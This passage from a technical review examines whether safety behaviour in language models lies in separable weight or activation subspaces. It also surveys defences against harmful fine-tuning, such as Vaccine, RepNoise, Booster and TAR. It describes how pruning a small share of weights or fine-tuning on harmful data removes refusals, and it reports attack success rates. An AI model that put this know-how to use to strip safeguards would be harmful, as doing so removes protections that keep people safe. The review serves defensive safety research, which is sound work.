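|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13 → 36 | 21 | 17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 → 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47 → 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61 → 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
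| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74 → 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

The researchers conclude that the strongest alignment directions are not specific to safety, because changing the weights along them has a large effect on the model whether the training data is useful or harmful.

The claim that these directions amplify both kinds of training *equally* seems too strong. In Llama-2 7B, the strongest quarter reproduced 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, against 10% for the random quarter. For accuracy, the figures were 40% and 30%. In the three largest models, the strongest quarter's lead over the random quarter was at most one point in accuracy, which could easily be noise, but was clearer in harmfulness. The alignment directions may therefore matter somewhat more for harmful behaviour than for mathematics, though they are clearly not specific to it.

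This still counts against Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update that lies along the alignment difference. According to these results, that is the most potent part of a harmful update. Safe LoRA's good scores on purely harmful data may come more from how much of the update it removed than from which part it kept.

### Trying to filter out the harm

A fine-tuning service is more likely to receive mixed data, so Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% unsafe answers. They then removed the part of the update along the strongest alignment directions. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen faster if the harm were concentrated in those directions. Compared with removing random directions, removing the alignment directions lowered accuracy more and reduced harmfulness no faster.

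The paper labels its tables for this experiment "parallel", and the scores rise with the share of directions, so the tables appear to show the effect of keeping directions rather than removing them. On that reading, the full mixed update raised Qwen-2.5 3B's accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping half the directions gave 65% accuracy and 1.69 harmfulness when they were the strongest alignment directions, and 64% and 1.57 when they were random.

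In Llama-2 7B, the full update raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. With half the directions, accuracy was 25% and harmfulness was 2.15, again whether the directions came from the alignment difference or a random matrix. This preserved half the accuracy gain with less than a third of the added harm, so the two do not always rise in proportion. But the random matrix achieved this without any information about alignment.

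### Comparing the updates directly

The strongest directions of $\Delta_A$ might be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main subspaces of different updates with each other. For updates $V$ and $W$, they took the fewest directions that held a chosen share of each update's energy, $k_V$ and $k_W$ of them, and made these the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$. The mode subspace overlap is

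$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}.$$

The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Random subspaces in $d$ dimensions have an expected overlap of $\max(k_V,k_W)/d$.

Alignment and harmful fine-tuning have opposite effects on a model's safety. If safety had its own subspace, both updates should use it, and they should overlap more with each other than with a mathematics update. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model, and sometimes they were the least similar. The closest pair was the mathematics and harmful updates for the aligned models, and the mathematics and safety updates for the safety-tuned models.

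Part of this may reflect how the updates were produced. The mathematics and harmful runs started from the same weights and used the same training settings, whereas the developers' alignment was a separate and much more elaborate process. That could make the two fine-tuning updates similar for reasons unrelated to what the model learned, but it does not explain why the mathematics update resembles the safety-tuning one.

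The activations showed the same lack of separation. The researchers ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful or toxic prompts through aligned and fine-tuned models, and compared the main directions of the activations in the later layers. The directions for harmful and mathematics prompts overlapped more than would be expected by chance, and in some cases more than those for the two harmful sets did with each other.

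The weight results also held for a Llama-3.2 1B model whose safety training used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model also failed to separate safety from learning. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed within about a point, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%, so the projections had not simply damaged the models or made them refuse everything.

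The experiments on $\Delta_S$ are less convincing because the safety tuning had too little effect for $\Delta_S$ to be a good place to look for a safety subspace. The tuning lowered the harmfulness score of the Llama-2 7B base model only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official aligned version scored 1.74.

### Cutting safety out of a model

An earlier study found parts of a model that seem to matter mainly for safety. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of two Llama-2 chat models for their importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary instructions. They then isolated the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary use. They call these weights "safety-critical neurons", although each is a single entry in a weight matrix.

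Removing about 3% of the weights raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. The result was similar for *ranks*, the components of a matrix defined by its singular vectors. About 2.5% of them contributed to safety but lay at right angles to those most important for ordinary tasks.

The subtraction was essential, because accuracy fell to about 35% when Wei and colleagues removed the most safety-relevant weights without first setting aside those that ordinary tasks also used. Removing only the most safety-relevant rank lowered it to 38%. So the strongest safety components also support general ability, and only a small remainder belongs mainly to safety. This largely reconciles the two studies, because Ponkshe and colleagues tested the strongest directions without first subtracting those that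 ordinary tasks need.

Wei's team tried to preserve safety by freezing the weights most important for it while fine-tuning the model on harmless instructions, but this helped much less with more training data. With ten training examples, freezing 67% of the weights lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 53% to 23%. With a hundred examples, it lowered the rate only from 94% to 89%. The team suggests that fine-tuning builds new pathways around the old safety mechanism. A component can be necessary for refusals in the original model without being enough to guarantee them after other weights change.

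Later results with frozen weights are mixed. Kim and colleagues tested SN-Tune, another method that freezes safety-critical neurons. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on mathematics, attacks succeeded 54.4% of the time with SN-Tune and 9.3% of the time without protection. Their own method, WSR-Tune, did far better, and in Llama-2-7B-Chat it protected as well with 1% of the parameters frozen as with 10%. They present WSR-Tune's change of coordinates as a response to the finding that safety and ordinary tasks are entangled.

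If a safety region can be isolated, a company that controls fine-tuning can try to shield it, but an attacker who holds the open weights can delete it. Wei's team therefore suggests making such regions harder to isolate, whereas a projection method would need them to be easy to isolate.

### Does the same region turn up twice?

If a safety region is a fixed part of a model, searches using different collections of harmful prompts should all identify the same region. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten collections and four search methods, including Wei's. For each method, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of components selected in all ten searches by the number selected in at least one.

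The overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72 for Wei's two scoring methods and a method that selects whole rows or columns. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 after the researchers removed components that ordinary tasks also use. A method based on LoRA weights had an overlap of 0.01 on a Mistral model, and the researchers could not identify consistent regions with a method that selects whole layers. They conclude that either no well-defined region exists or current methods cannot find it reliably.

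Agreement across all ten selections is a strict test, however. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would overlap by about 0.005, and ten would share almost nothing. When Li and colleagues selected the top 1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap was 0.29, or 0.18 after the subtraction. Some weights do seem to recur across the selections, but many others depend on the prompts. A defender who builds a constraint from one collection of prompts could protect the recurring weights and miss many of the others.

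### Guard models

Safety might be easier to isolate in guard models, which are classifiers that do little besides screen requests for another model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions and tracked how the models' activations separated harmful from harmless prompts.

Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. Its activations no longer differed between harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty on activation changes inside a 32-dimensional safety subspace, weighting some directions more heavily than others. This time the model refused 15 of the 20 prompts, and the geometry of its activations was almost the same as before fine-tuning. The researchers argue that guard models concentrate safety in a few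 directions, and that this makes them efficient but fragile.

The other two models fit this account less well. After fine-tuning, WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one, yet by one measure its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better. LlamaGuard's refusals rose from one to three, perhaps because a guard model normally outputs a label and refusals are a poor way to score it. In a larger and more informative test of WildGuard, attack success rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the penalty.

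These results show that preserving certain activations can preserve safety, but not that those activations concern only safety. Hossain and colleagues built their subspace from the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activation, together with the variation within each group. That difference supplies only one of the 32 directions, and the other 31 mostly reflect whatever else varied among the prompts. Granite Guardian's outputs had also become incoherent, which suggests a general breakdown, and the study reports no general-ability score that would rule this out. The researchers also did not test deliberately harmful training data.

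### What the negative result leaves open

The overlap measure used by Ponkshe and colleagues would probably miss a very small safety subspace. If each update has 100 main directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is 0.024, and sharing one more direction exactly would raise it by only about 0.01. Yet one direction can matter a great deal, since in earlier work that the researchers cite, adding or removing a single activation direction switched refusals on or off. They regard this as local control over one version of a model and say it does not establish a subspace that survives fine-tuning.

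Harmful and harmless prompts can be easy to tell apart even when their activations overlap. Wei and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads, and for more than half the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. The main directions of activation probably reflect features that all prompts share, such as grammar, while the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may lie in weaker directions. The evidence from activations is therefore against a separate subspace for harmful prompts, but not against a linear boundary between harmful and harmless ones.

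Null-space methods require only that a new task's activations lie partly outside the space that harmful prompts use, so they can work even if no direction encodes only safety. Suppose a harmful prompt produces the activation $(1,0)$ and a mathematics prompt produces $(0.8,0.6)$, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.8. The weight update $[0,5]$ changes the layer's output by $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ on the mathematics prompt and by 0 on the harmful prompt. Overlap makes learning harder because the update has to be larger, but it prevents learning only when the task's activations lie entirely inside the protected space.

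This may explain why GuardSpace reports a good trade-off despite the overlap that Ponkshe's team found. The null-space projector lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points in the main GSM8K test by Zhang and colleagues. Ponkshe's team compared the strongest activation directions, whereas GuardSpace trains in directions that harmful prompts barely use. The negative result therefore weakens the case for Safe LoRA and AsFT, which rely on weight differences, much more than the case for GuardSpace.

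*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves, under a simplified model of activations, that sparse autoencoder features can identify a safety subspace to any desired accuracy, while a search in the original activations always leaves some error. But the proof assumes that a distinct set of safety-relevant features exists, which is much of what is in dispute.

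*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues against relying on separation even where it exists, because fine-tuning can start at right angles to the safety-critical directions and still bend towards them as the weights move and the gradient changes. Under its conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. An exact null-space constraint on every layer would still preserve the responses to the sampled prompts, whatever path the training took. Approximate constraints, and methods that only check the angle at the start, don't guarantee this.

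### An experiment that could settle it

GuardSpace's projector may work because it protects safety, or because it keeps the model's responses to text in general close to what they were. Comparing it with no projector cannot distinguish these explanations. Results from Zhang and colleagues hint at the second. Of the prompt collections they tried, RealToxicityPrompts gave the lowest harmful score, and it consists of sentence openings from the web rather than requests for dangerous help.

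A better control would be a projector built from harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in subject, length and style. Researchers could fine-tune the same model on the same partly harmful data with projectors built from the harmful prompts, the harmless prompts, the alignment difference and random directions. Each projector should remove the same number of directions and the same share of the activations' energy. *RefusalGuard* makes a similar comparison by training one architecture with and without its penalty that preserves refusal geometry, but does not test whether a penalty built from harmless prompts would work as well.

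School mathematics is an easy test because it has little in common with most harmful requests, so a model can learn it without changing much of what refusals depend on. Chemistry or computer security would be harder, because useful and harmful prompts in those fields draw on the same knowledge. The harmful test prompts should come from categories absent from the sample that defines the projector.

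If using the harmful-prompt projector led to fewer harmful answers than using the harmless-prompt one at the same task accuracy, including on unfamiliar categories, safety would be separable enough for a defence to use, even without a subspace of its own. If the two did equally well, or if the advantage disappeared in chemistry and security, Ponkshe and colleagues' interpretation would also apply to null-space methods.

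## Training the released model to resist harmful fine-tuning

Someone who downloads a model can leave out null-space projectors and safety penalties when fine-tuning it. With a release-time defence, the developer instead tries to publish weights that work normally but resist harmful fine-tuning.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, made an early case for this approach. They argued that export controls, access agreements and licences can all fail once weights circulate freely, as they did when Meta's Llama leaked despite restricted access. The weights themselves should then be a last line of defence. Ideally, an attacker would gain nothing by starting from the released model instead of an untrained one. They measured the attacker's gain as

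$$\mathcal{E}^{n}(\theta) = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $\theta^r$ for random ones, and $D_n$ for $n$ examples of the harmful task. $M$ measures performance on that task, and $f$ ranges over the training procedures within the attacker's budget. If the result is zero or less, the released model gives the attacker no head start over random weights. A small classifier might meet this standard, but a useful chat model probably can't for most harmful tasks, because the ability to write and reason is already a large head start.

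Defenders follow two main strategies. *Anchoring* defences aim to stop harmful training from making progress. *Self-destruction* defences allow that progress but aim to make the model's general ability collapse as training proceeds. Zloczower and colleagues class the method in *Self-Destructing Models* as anchoring, despite the paper's title.

They sorted fifteen defences in this way and found that the training losses follow four templates. Each template builds on an ordinary alignment loss,

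$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_s(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_c(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the prediction loss on refusals of harmful prompts and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the capability loss. The templates differ in how they represent the future attacker.

| Template | Examples | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under bounded changes | Vaccine | Anchoring |
| Removal of harmful information | RepNoise | Anchoring |
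| Look-ahead against a simulated attack | MLAC, Booster, TAR | Anchoring |
| Look-ahead against a simulated attack | CTRAP | Self-destruction |
| Coupling harmful progress to loss of ability | SEAM, SDD | Self-destruction |

### Stability under bounded changes

A defender can train a model to keep refusing even when something disturbs its weights or activations:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(1)}(\theta) = \lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta).$$

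In this formula, $\delta$ is a disturbance, $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances the model should withstand, and $\lambda$ weights an extra capability term. The maximum selects the disturbance that damages alignment most, and training lowers the loss under that disturbance. Harmful fine-tuning must then move the model out of a whole region in which it refuses. LoX is meant to reach a similar region by extrapolation, without further training.

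In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) disturb the model's activations while training it to refuse. They found that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the activations that the original safety examples produce, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. They call this "harmful embedding drift" and suspect that it breaks refusals. If they are right, a model that has learned to refuse with disturbed activations should tolerate the drift better.

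Each training step needs two passes through the model. The first takes harmful prompts with safe answers and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations $e_l$ of every layer $l$. Vaccine scales these gradients to a chosen overall size $\rho$:

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla_{e_1,\dots,e_L}\mathcal{L} \rVert}.$$

The resulting shifts $\epsilon_l$ are approximately the ones that raise the loss most for their size. If a model had two layers with gradients of 3 and 4, the combined length would be 5, and $\rho = 2$ would give shifts of 1.2 and 1.6. In the second pass, Vaccine adds the shifts to the activations and updates the weights to lower the resulting loss. Using two passes doubles the training time. Random shifts would save a pass, but they work much worse. In one comparison, gradient-based shifts gave a harmful score of 49.0% and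 a task accuracy of 93.6%, while random shifts gave 56.0% and 73.8%.

In the main test, the researchers aligned Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews, with some harmful examples mixed in. When 5% of the data was harmful, the harmful score was 42.8% with Vaccine and 52.6% with ordinary alignment. Accuracy on the reviews was 93.0% with Vaccine, 1.8 points lower than without it. When 20% of the data was harmful, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by only 3.4 points. These scores are high partly because the initial alignment was weak. The Vaccine model scored 43.8% before any fine-tuning on reviews, so the method mostly kept an unsafe model from getting worse.

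Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. They assume most of the data is harmless, and the method protects only against drift of roughly the size used in training. A developer could publish weights trained this way, but an attacker would then decide how much of the fine-tuning data is harmful.

### Removing harmful information from activations

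The removal template tries to erase the information in a model's activations that would help it produce harmful answers:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(2)}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h) - \beta \mathcal{L}_h(\theta).$$

$D_h$ is a set of harmful prompts and answers, and $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the harmful loss, which training raises because of the minus sign. The penalty $R_{\text{purge}}$ is high when activations on harmful text still have useful structure. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of these two terms.

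Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, used this approach for their anchoring defence, RepNoise. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The stability term is the prediction loss on harmless text, and it preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The ascent term is the prediction loss on harmful answers. Raising this loss makes those answers unlikely, but it mostly changes the last layers. The earlier layers keep the harmful information, so fine-tuning can quickly make the model use it again.

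The noise term deals with those earlier layers. It measures how far the activations $Z$ that harmful text $X$ produces are from random noise:

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z \mid X)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is standard Gaussian noise, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two distributions are identical. If every harmful text produced the same distribution of noise, later layers could not tell from the activations which text had gone in. In practice, the researchers used a different distance that they could estimate from samples, and applied it layer by layer. They also proved, in a simplified model of training, that reducing the information activations carry about harmful inputs makes fine-tuning less likely to reach harmful weights.

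They tested which layers the defence needs to change by freezing some of them while building it. After the mildest attack, the average harmfulness of the model's answers, on a classifier's scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 with every layer trainable and 0.10 with layers 20 to 31 frozen. With the first ten layers frozen it was 0.73, worse than the undefended model's 0.47, so the defence evidently depends most on changes to the early layers.

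In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful questions and answers at six attack strengths. Harmfulness rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74 without a defence, and to between 0.08 and 0.13 with RepNoise. When the researchers removed RepNoise's noise term, harmfulness reached between 0.26 and 0.77. RepNoise had little effect on general ability, as MMLU accuracy went from 46% to 45% and no other general test fell by more than two points. The defended model learned harmless writing tasks as well as before, and it also resisted training on categories of harm that the researchers had held back from the defence.

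However, those categories came from the same dataset. Rosati and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a different set of harmful questions or using a stronger attack with thoroughly tuned settings can break the defence. RepNoise therefore depends on the defender having data similar to the attacker's, which the researchers doubt will usually be the case.

### Looking ahead to the attack

Look-ahead defences rehearse the attack. The defender fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data and adjusts the original according to how the copy turns out:

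$$\mathcal{L}^{(3)}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \mathrm{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h).$$

$\theta'$ is the weights of the attacked copy. The penalty $R$ is low when that copy behaves as the defender wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The formula can serve either strategy, because the defender may want a copy that still resists or one that no longer works.

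The method of Henderson and colleagues, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), is an early example. They wanted a model to identify people's professions from short biographies but not their gender. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker takes $K$ training steps towards identifying gender. In the outer loop, the defender updates the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \Big( \ell^{d} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \ell^{h}_{k} \Big).$$

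The update, with step size $\eta$, lowers $\ell^d$, the loss on professions, and raises $\ell^h_k$, the attacker's loss after $k$ steps. Over time, the simulated attacker also learns a better starting classifier and a better learning rate. A further correction keeps the model from reaching a very high attacker's loss by always giving the wrong gender, because an attacker could simply reverse those answers.

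The researchers protected BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Attackers who fine-tuned it to identify gender then did only about as well as if they had started from random weights, however many examples they had. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000. A version that trained against a gender classifier without simulating any fine-tuning gave no protection. The model remained good at identifying professions, but the defence had trained it on that task. MLAC assumes that the defender knows which task to block and has data for it, which is easier to satisfy for a two-way classification than for everything a chat model might do.

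### Booster's single step

Simulating many steps is expensive in a large model. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulated just one and penalized the progress it makes:

$$\min_{w}\; f(w) + \lambda \left( h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert}\right) \right).$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $f$ for the alignment loss, $h$ for the harmful loss and $\alpha$ for the length of the simulated step. The expression in brackets is how much the step lowers the harmful loss.

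The penalty depends on how steep the harmful loss is, not on how high it is. Take the one-weight loss $h(w) = (w-3)^2$ and a step of 0.1 towards the minimum. From $w = 1$, the step lowers the loss from 4 to 3.61, a drop of 0.39. From $w = 2.8$, it lowers the loss from 0.04 to 0.01, a drop of only 0.03. The penalty is therefore smaller at the second position, even though the model there already predicts harmful answers well, so the alignment loss has to keep the model refusing. Consistent with this, measurements on Llama-2-7B showed that the Booster model started fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than the ordinarily aligned model, but its loss then fell more slowly.

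The exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives, which are very costly, so Booster approximates it. Each update uses the gradient of $f$, the gradient of $h$ at the current weights, and the gradient of $h$ again after the simulated step:

$$\nabla f(w) + \lambda\big(\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w')\big),$$

where $w'$ stands for the weights after that step. Computing three gradients instead of one lengthened alignment from about half an hour to just under two hours.

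The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2-7B on film reviews mixed with 10% harmful data. The harmful score was 8.3% with Booster, 28.3% with Vaccine and 33.7% with ordinary alignment, and accuracy on the reviews stayed at 93%. On Qwen2-7B, Booster lowered the score from 25.5% to 1.6%. When the fine-tuning dataset was two and a half times as large, the harmful score on Llama-2-7B rose to 50.9% with Booster, compared with 75.3% after ordinary alignment. On general instruction data, Booster lowered the score only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

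Booster also needs careful tuning. Raising $\lambda$ from 20 to 100 increased the harmful score from 5.2% to 77.2%. Like Vaccine, Booster assumes a fine-tuning service and mostly harmless data. It also assumes that the attacker's harmful examples resemble the defender's and that making one step less effective will slow a long series of steps. The tests measured ability only by accuracy on the fine-tuned task, so they provide little evidence about how much Booster reduces general ability.

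### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine works on activations and Booster on weight updates, so a developer can use both. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, merged them into a single training step called VaccineBooster:

$$g_{\text{final}} = g_s + \lambda(g_h - \tilde{g}_h).$$

The safety gradient $g_s$ comes from a pass with shifted activations, as in Vaccine. The other two terms are Booster's harmful gradients before and after a simulated step. Each combined step takes about four passes.

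Akram and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with Vaccine, Booster and VaccineBooster, then fine-tuned each version on purely harmful data. The VaccineBooster model produced the least harmful content, scoring 0.315 on OpenAI's moderation tool, against 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. But it refused only 20% of harmful requests, compared with 50% for Booster and 30% for Vaccine. They suggest that shifting activations mainly affects what a model writes, whereas weakening harmful updates mainly preserves refusals.

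The evidence for this trade-off is weak. The test used ten prompts, so the gap between 20% and 50% is only three answers and is not statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the VaccineBooster run with the same settings, the model refused 40%. They had no undefended model for comparison and did not measure general ability. Huang and colleagues had earlier combined the two methods and got an average harmful score of 41.2%, lower than Booster alone (45.1%) or Vaccine alone (62.1%), though task accuracy was 0.7 points lower than with Booster. They did not count refusals separately, so their result neither confirms nor rules out the trade-off.

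### TAR's simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended multi-step look-ahead to a chat model with 8 billion parameters. They designed their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), for open weights, assuming an attacker who can change the weights in any way but won't spend a large fraction of the model's original training cost.

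TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which need not survive fine-tuning. To restrict hazardous knowledge, the researchers assign a fixed random vector to each token and train the model's activations on hazardous text to align with those vectors. To protect refusals, they start from the refusals that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already has. The main training then minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}}).$$

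$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over simulated attacks. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard still holds after an attack, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model keeps its general ability. $D_{\text{TR}}$ and $D_{\text{retain}}$ are the datasets used to compute these losses, and the $\lambda$ values weight the two losses.

In the inner loop, TAR picks one of several kinds of attack and fine-tunes the current model with it for 64 steps. It computes the tamper-resistance loss at regular intervals, on examples that the simulated attacker did not train on. One run therefore simulates attacks of different lengths, which saves a lot of computation.

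In the outer update, TAR computes gradients at the attacked weights but applies them to the weights from before the attack. This shortcut assumes that the attack would shift the weights by the same amount from the new starting point. Suppose an attack moves a weight from 1.0 to 1.5, where the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss is 2. With a step size of 0.1, TAR lowers the original weight from 1.0 to 0.8. If the attack again adds 0.5, the weight ends at 1.3, where the loss should be about 0.4 lower. A real attack from the new starting point may take a different path, so TAR simulates new attacks as the weights change. Training the knowledge safeguards took 750 rounds of simulated attacks and updates.

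Each outer update also includes the gradient of the retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual prediction loss on harmless text $x$. The second part penalizes any difference between the model's activations $h_\theta(x)$ and those of $\theta_0$, the model with only the initial safeguard. Without this term, the easiest way to resist every attack would be to fill the weights with noise.

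### Choosing the loss for knowledge and for refusals

The obvious tamper-resistance loss is the attacker's own prediction loss with its sign reversed, much as in MLAC. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss shoot up in the first few steps, after which it quickly came down again. For hazardous knowledge they therefore chose to maximize entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions:

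$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v.$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. Llama-3 can choose among 128,256 tokens, so $H$ is highest, at about 11.76, when each has a probability of 1/128,256. The attacker's loss is then also about 11.76, because the correct token is no more likely than any other. By the end of TAR's training, entropy stayed high throughout the simulated attacks.

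The attacker's loss also stayed high for longer than 64 steps. In one test of 1,000 steps, it never fell below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.1% for the correct token. Simulating longer attacks during the defence also lengthened the period of high loss, so a developer can increase resistance by using more computing power.

Entropy is a poor goal for refusals because a refusal has to be coherent, so TAR uses the loss from direct preference optimization instead. For each harmful prompt, this loss compares a refusal with a harmful answer, and it falls as the model's preference for the refusal grows relative to a reference model's. The simulated attacker trains on harmful answers, and the outer update is meant to keep the attacked copy preferring refusals. Zloczower and colleagues point out that this does not necessarily make the harmful loss flat.

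### TAR's reported resistance

The knowledge safeguards performed much better than the refusal safeguard. The researchers tested the biology version against 26 fine-tuning attacks, and the chemistry and cybersecurity versions against 24 each. Attacks normally ran for 500 steps, and they repeated each one three times. They measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP tests, where guessing scores 25%, and general ability with the MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

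| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, unprotected model | Hazardous knowledge, TAR after attacks | General ability, unprotected model | General ability, TAR before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

In biology, the best rival method let the attacks restore hazardous accuracy to 61.3% on average. TAR's advantage is therefore large, but it also lowers general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points. A lower $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ reduces this loss. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ set to 1, the biology model kept 62.5% general accuracy, and its hazardous accuracy after attacks was 39.9%, only 4.7 points higher than with a value of 4. Many developers would probably prefer that version.

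Most of TAR's resistance comes from simulating attacks during training. A model with only the initial safeguard scored 27.3% on hazardous biology questions before fine-tuning attacks and 61.6% after them. Resistance also depends on which attacks are simulated. Under one kind of attack that had broken earlier versions of TAR, a model trained without simulating it reached 58.7%. Adding a short version of that attack to training lowered the score to 29.7%. Defenders can therefore repair known weaknesses, but the results suggest that they need to anticipate the attack. Even the final version was less reliable against LoRA fine-tuning and some learning rates not simulated in training.

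To test refusals, the researchers measured how often jailbreaks succeeded after each of five attacks. The average was 63.9% for the TAR model and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before the attacks, however, jailbreaks succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the ordinary one. The TAR model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. These are large losses for an 8.6-point improvement after tampering.

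Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed in their abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, but changed this to hundreds in the published version. Outside researchers had found that the results at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the training data. The team traced this to data-loading software that did not apply their random seeds, so the test attacks reused data orders from TAR's own training. After the correction, the attacker's loss still stayed on its plateau for 500 steps, but beyond that it varied from run to run. The team also found hazardous material in the data meant to preserve general ability, and retrained the models without it.

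An honest user can still teach a TAR model new subjects. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when TAR successfully resists a harmful attack, the attacked model usually does badly on general tests too, so part of its protection looks like self-destruction even though TAR was designed as an anchoring defence.

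### Making harmful training ruin the model

Self-destruction defences seek this damage deliberately, so researchers who test them have to track general ability throughout the attack.

CTRAP uses the look-ahead formula. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it simulates one harmful training step, as Booster does, and then gives the attacked copy ordinary dialogue. Booster trains the model so that the harmful step makes little progress, whereas CTRAP's penalty $R(\theta')$ is low if the copy responds to the dialogue with a fixed error token. The alignment loss keeps the original model useful, so the aim is a model that works until someone trains it in a harmful direction. CTRAP assumes that a real attack will move the weights in much the same direction as the simulated step, and that the damage will persist as training continues.

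The coupling template dispenses with the simulated attack and links harmful progress directly to loss of ability:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(4)}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c).$$

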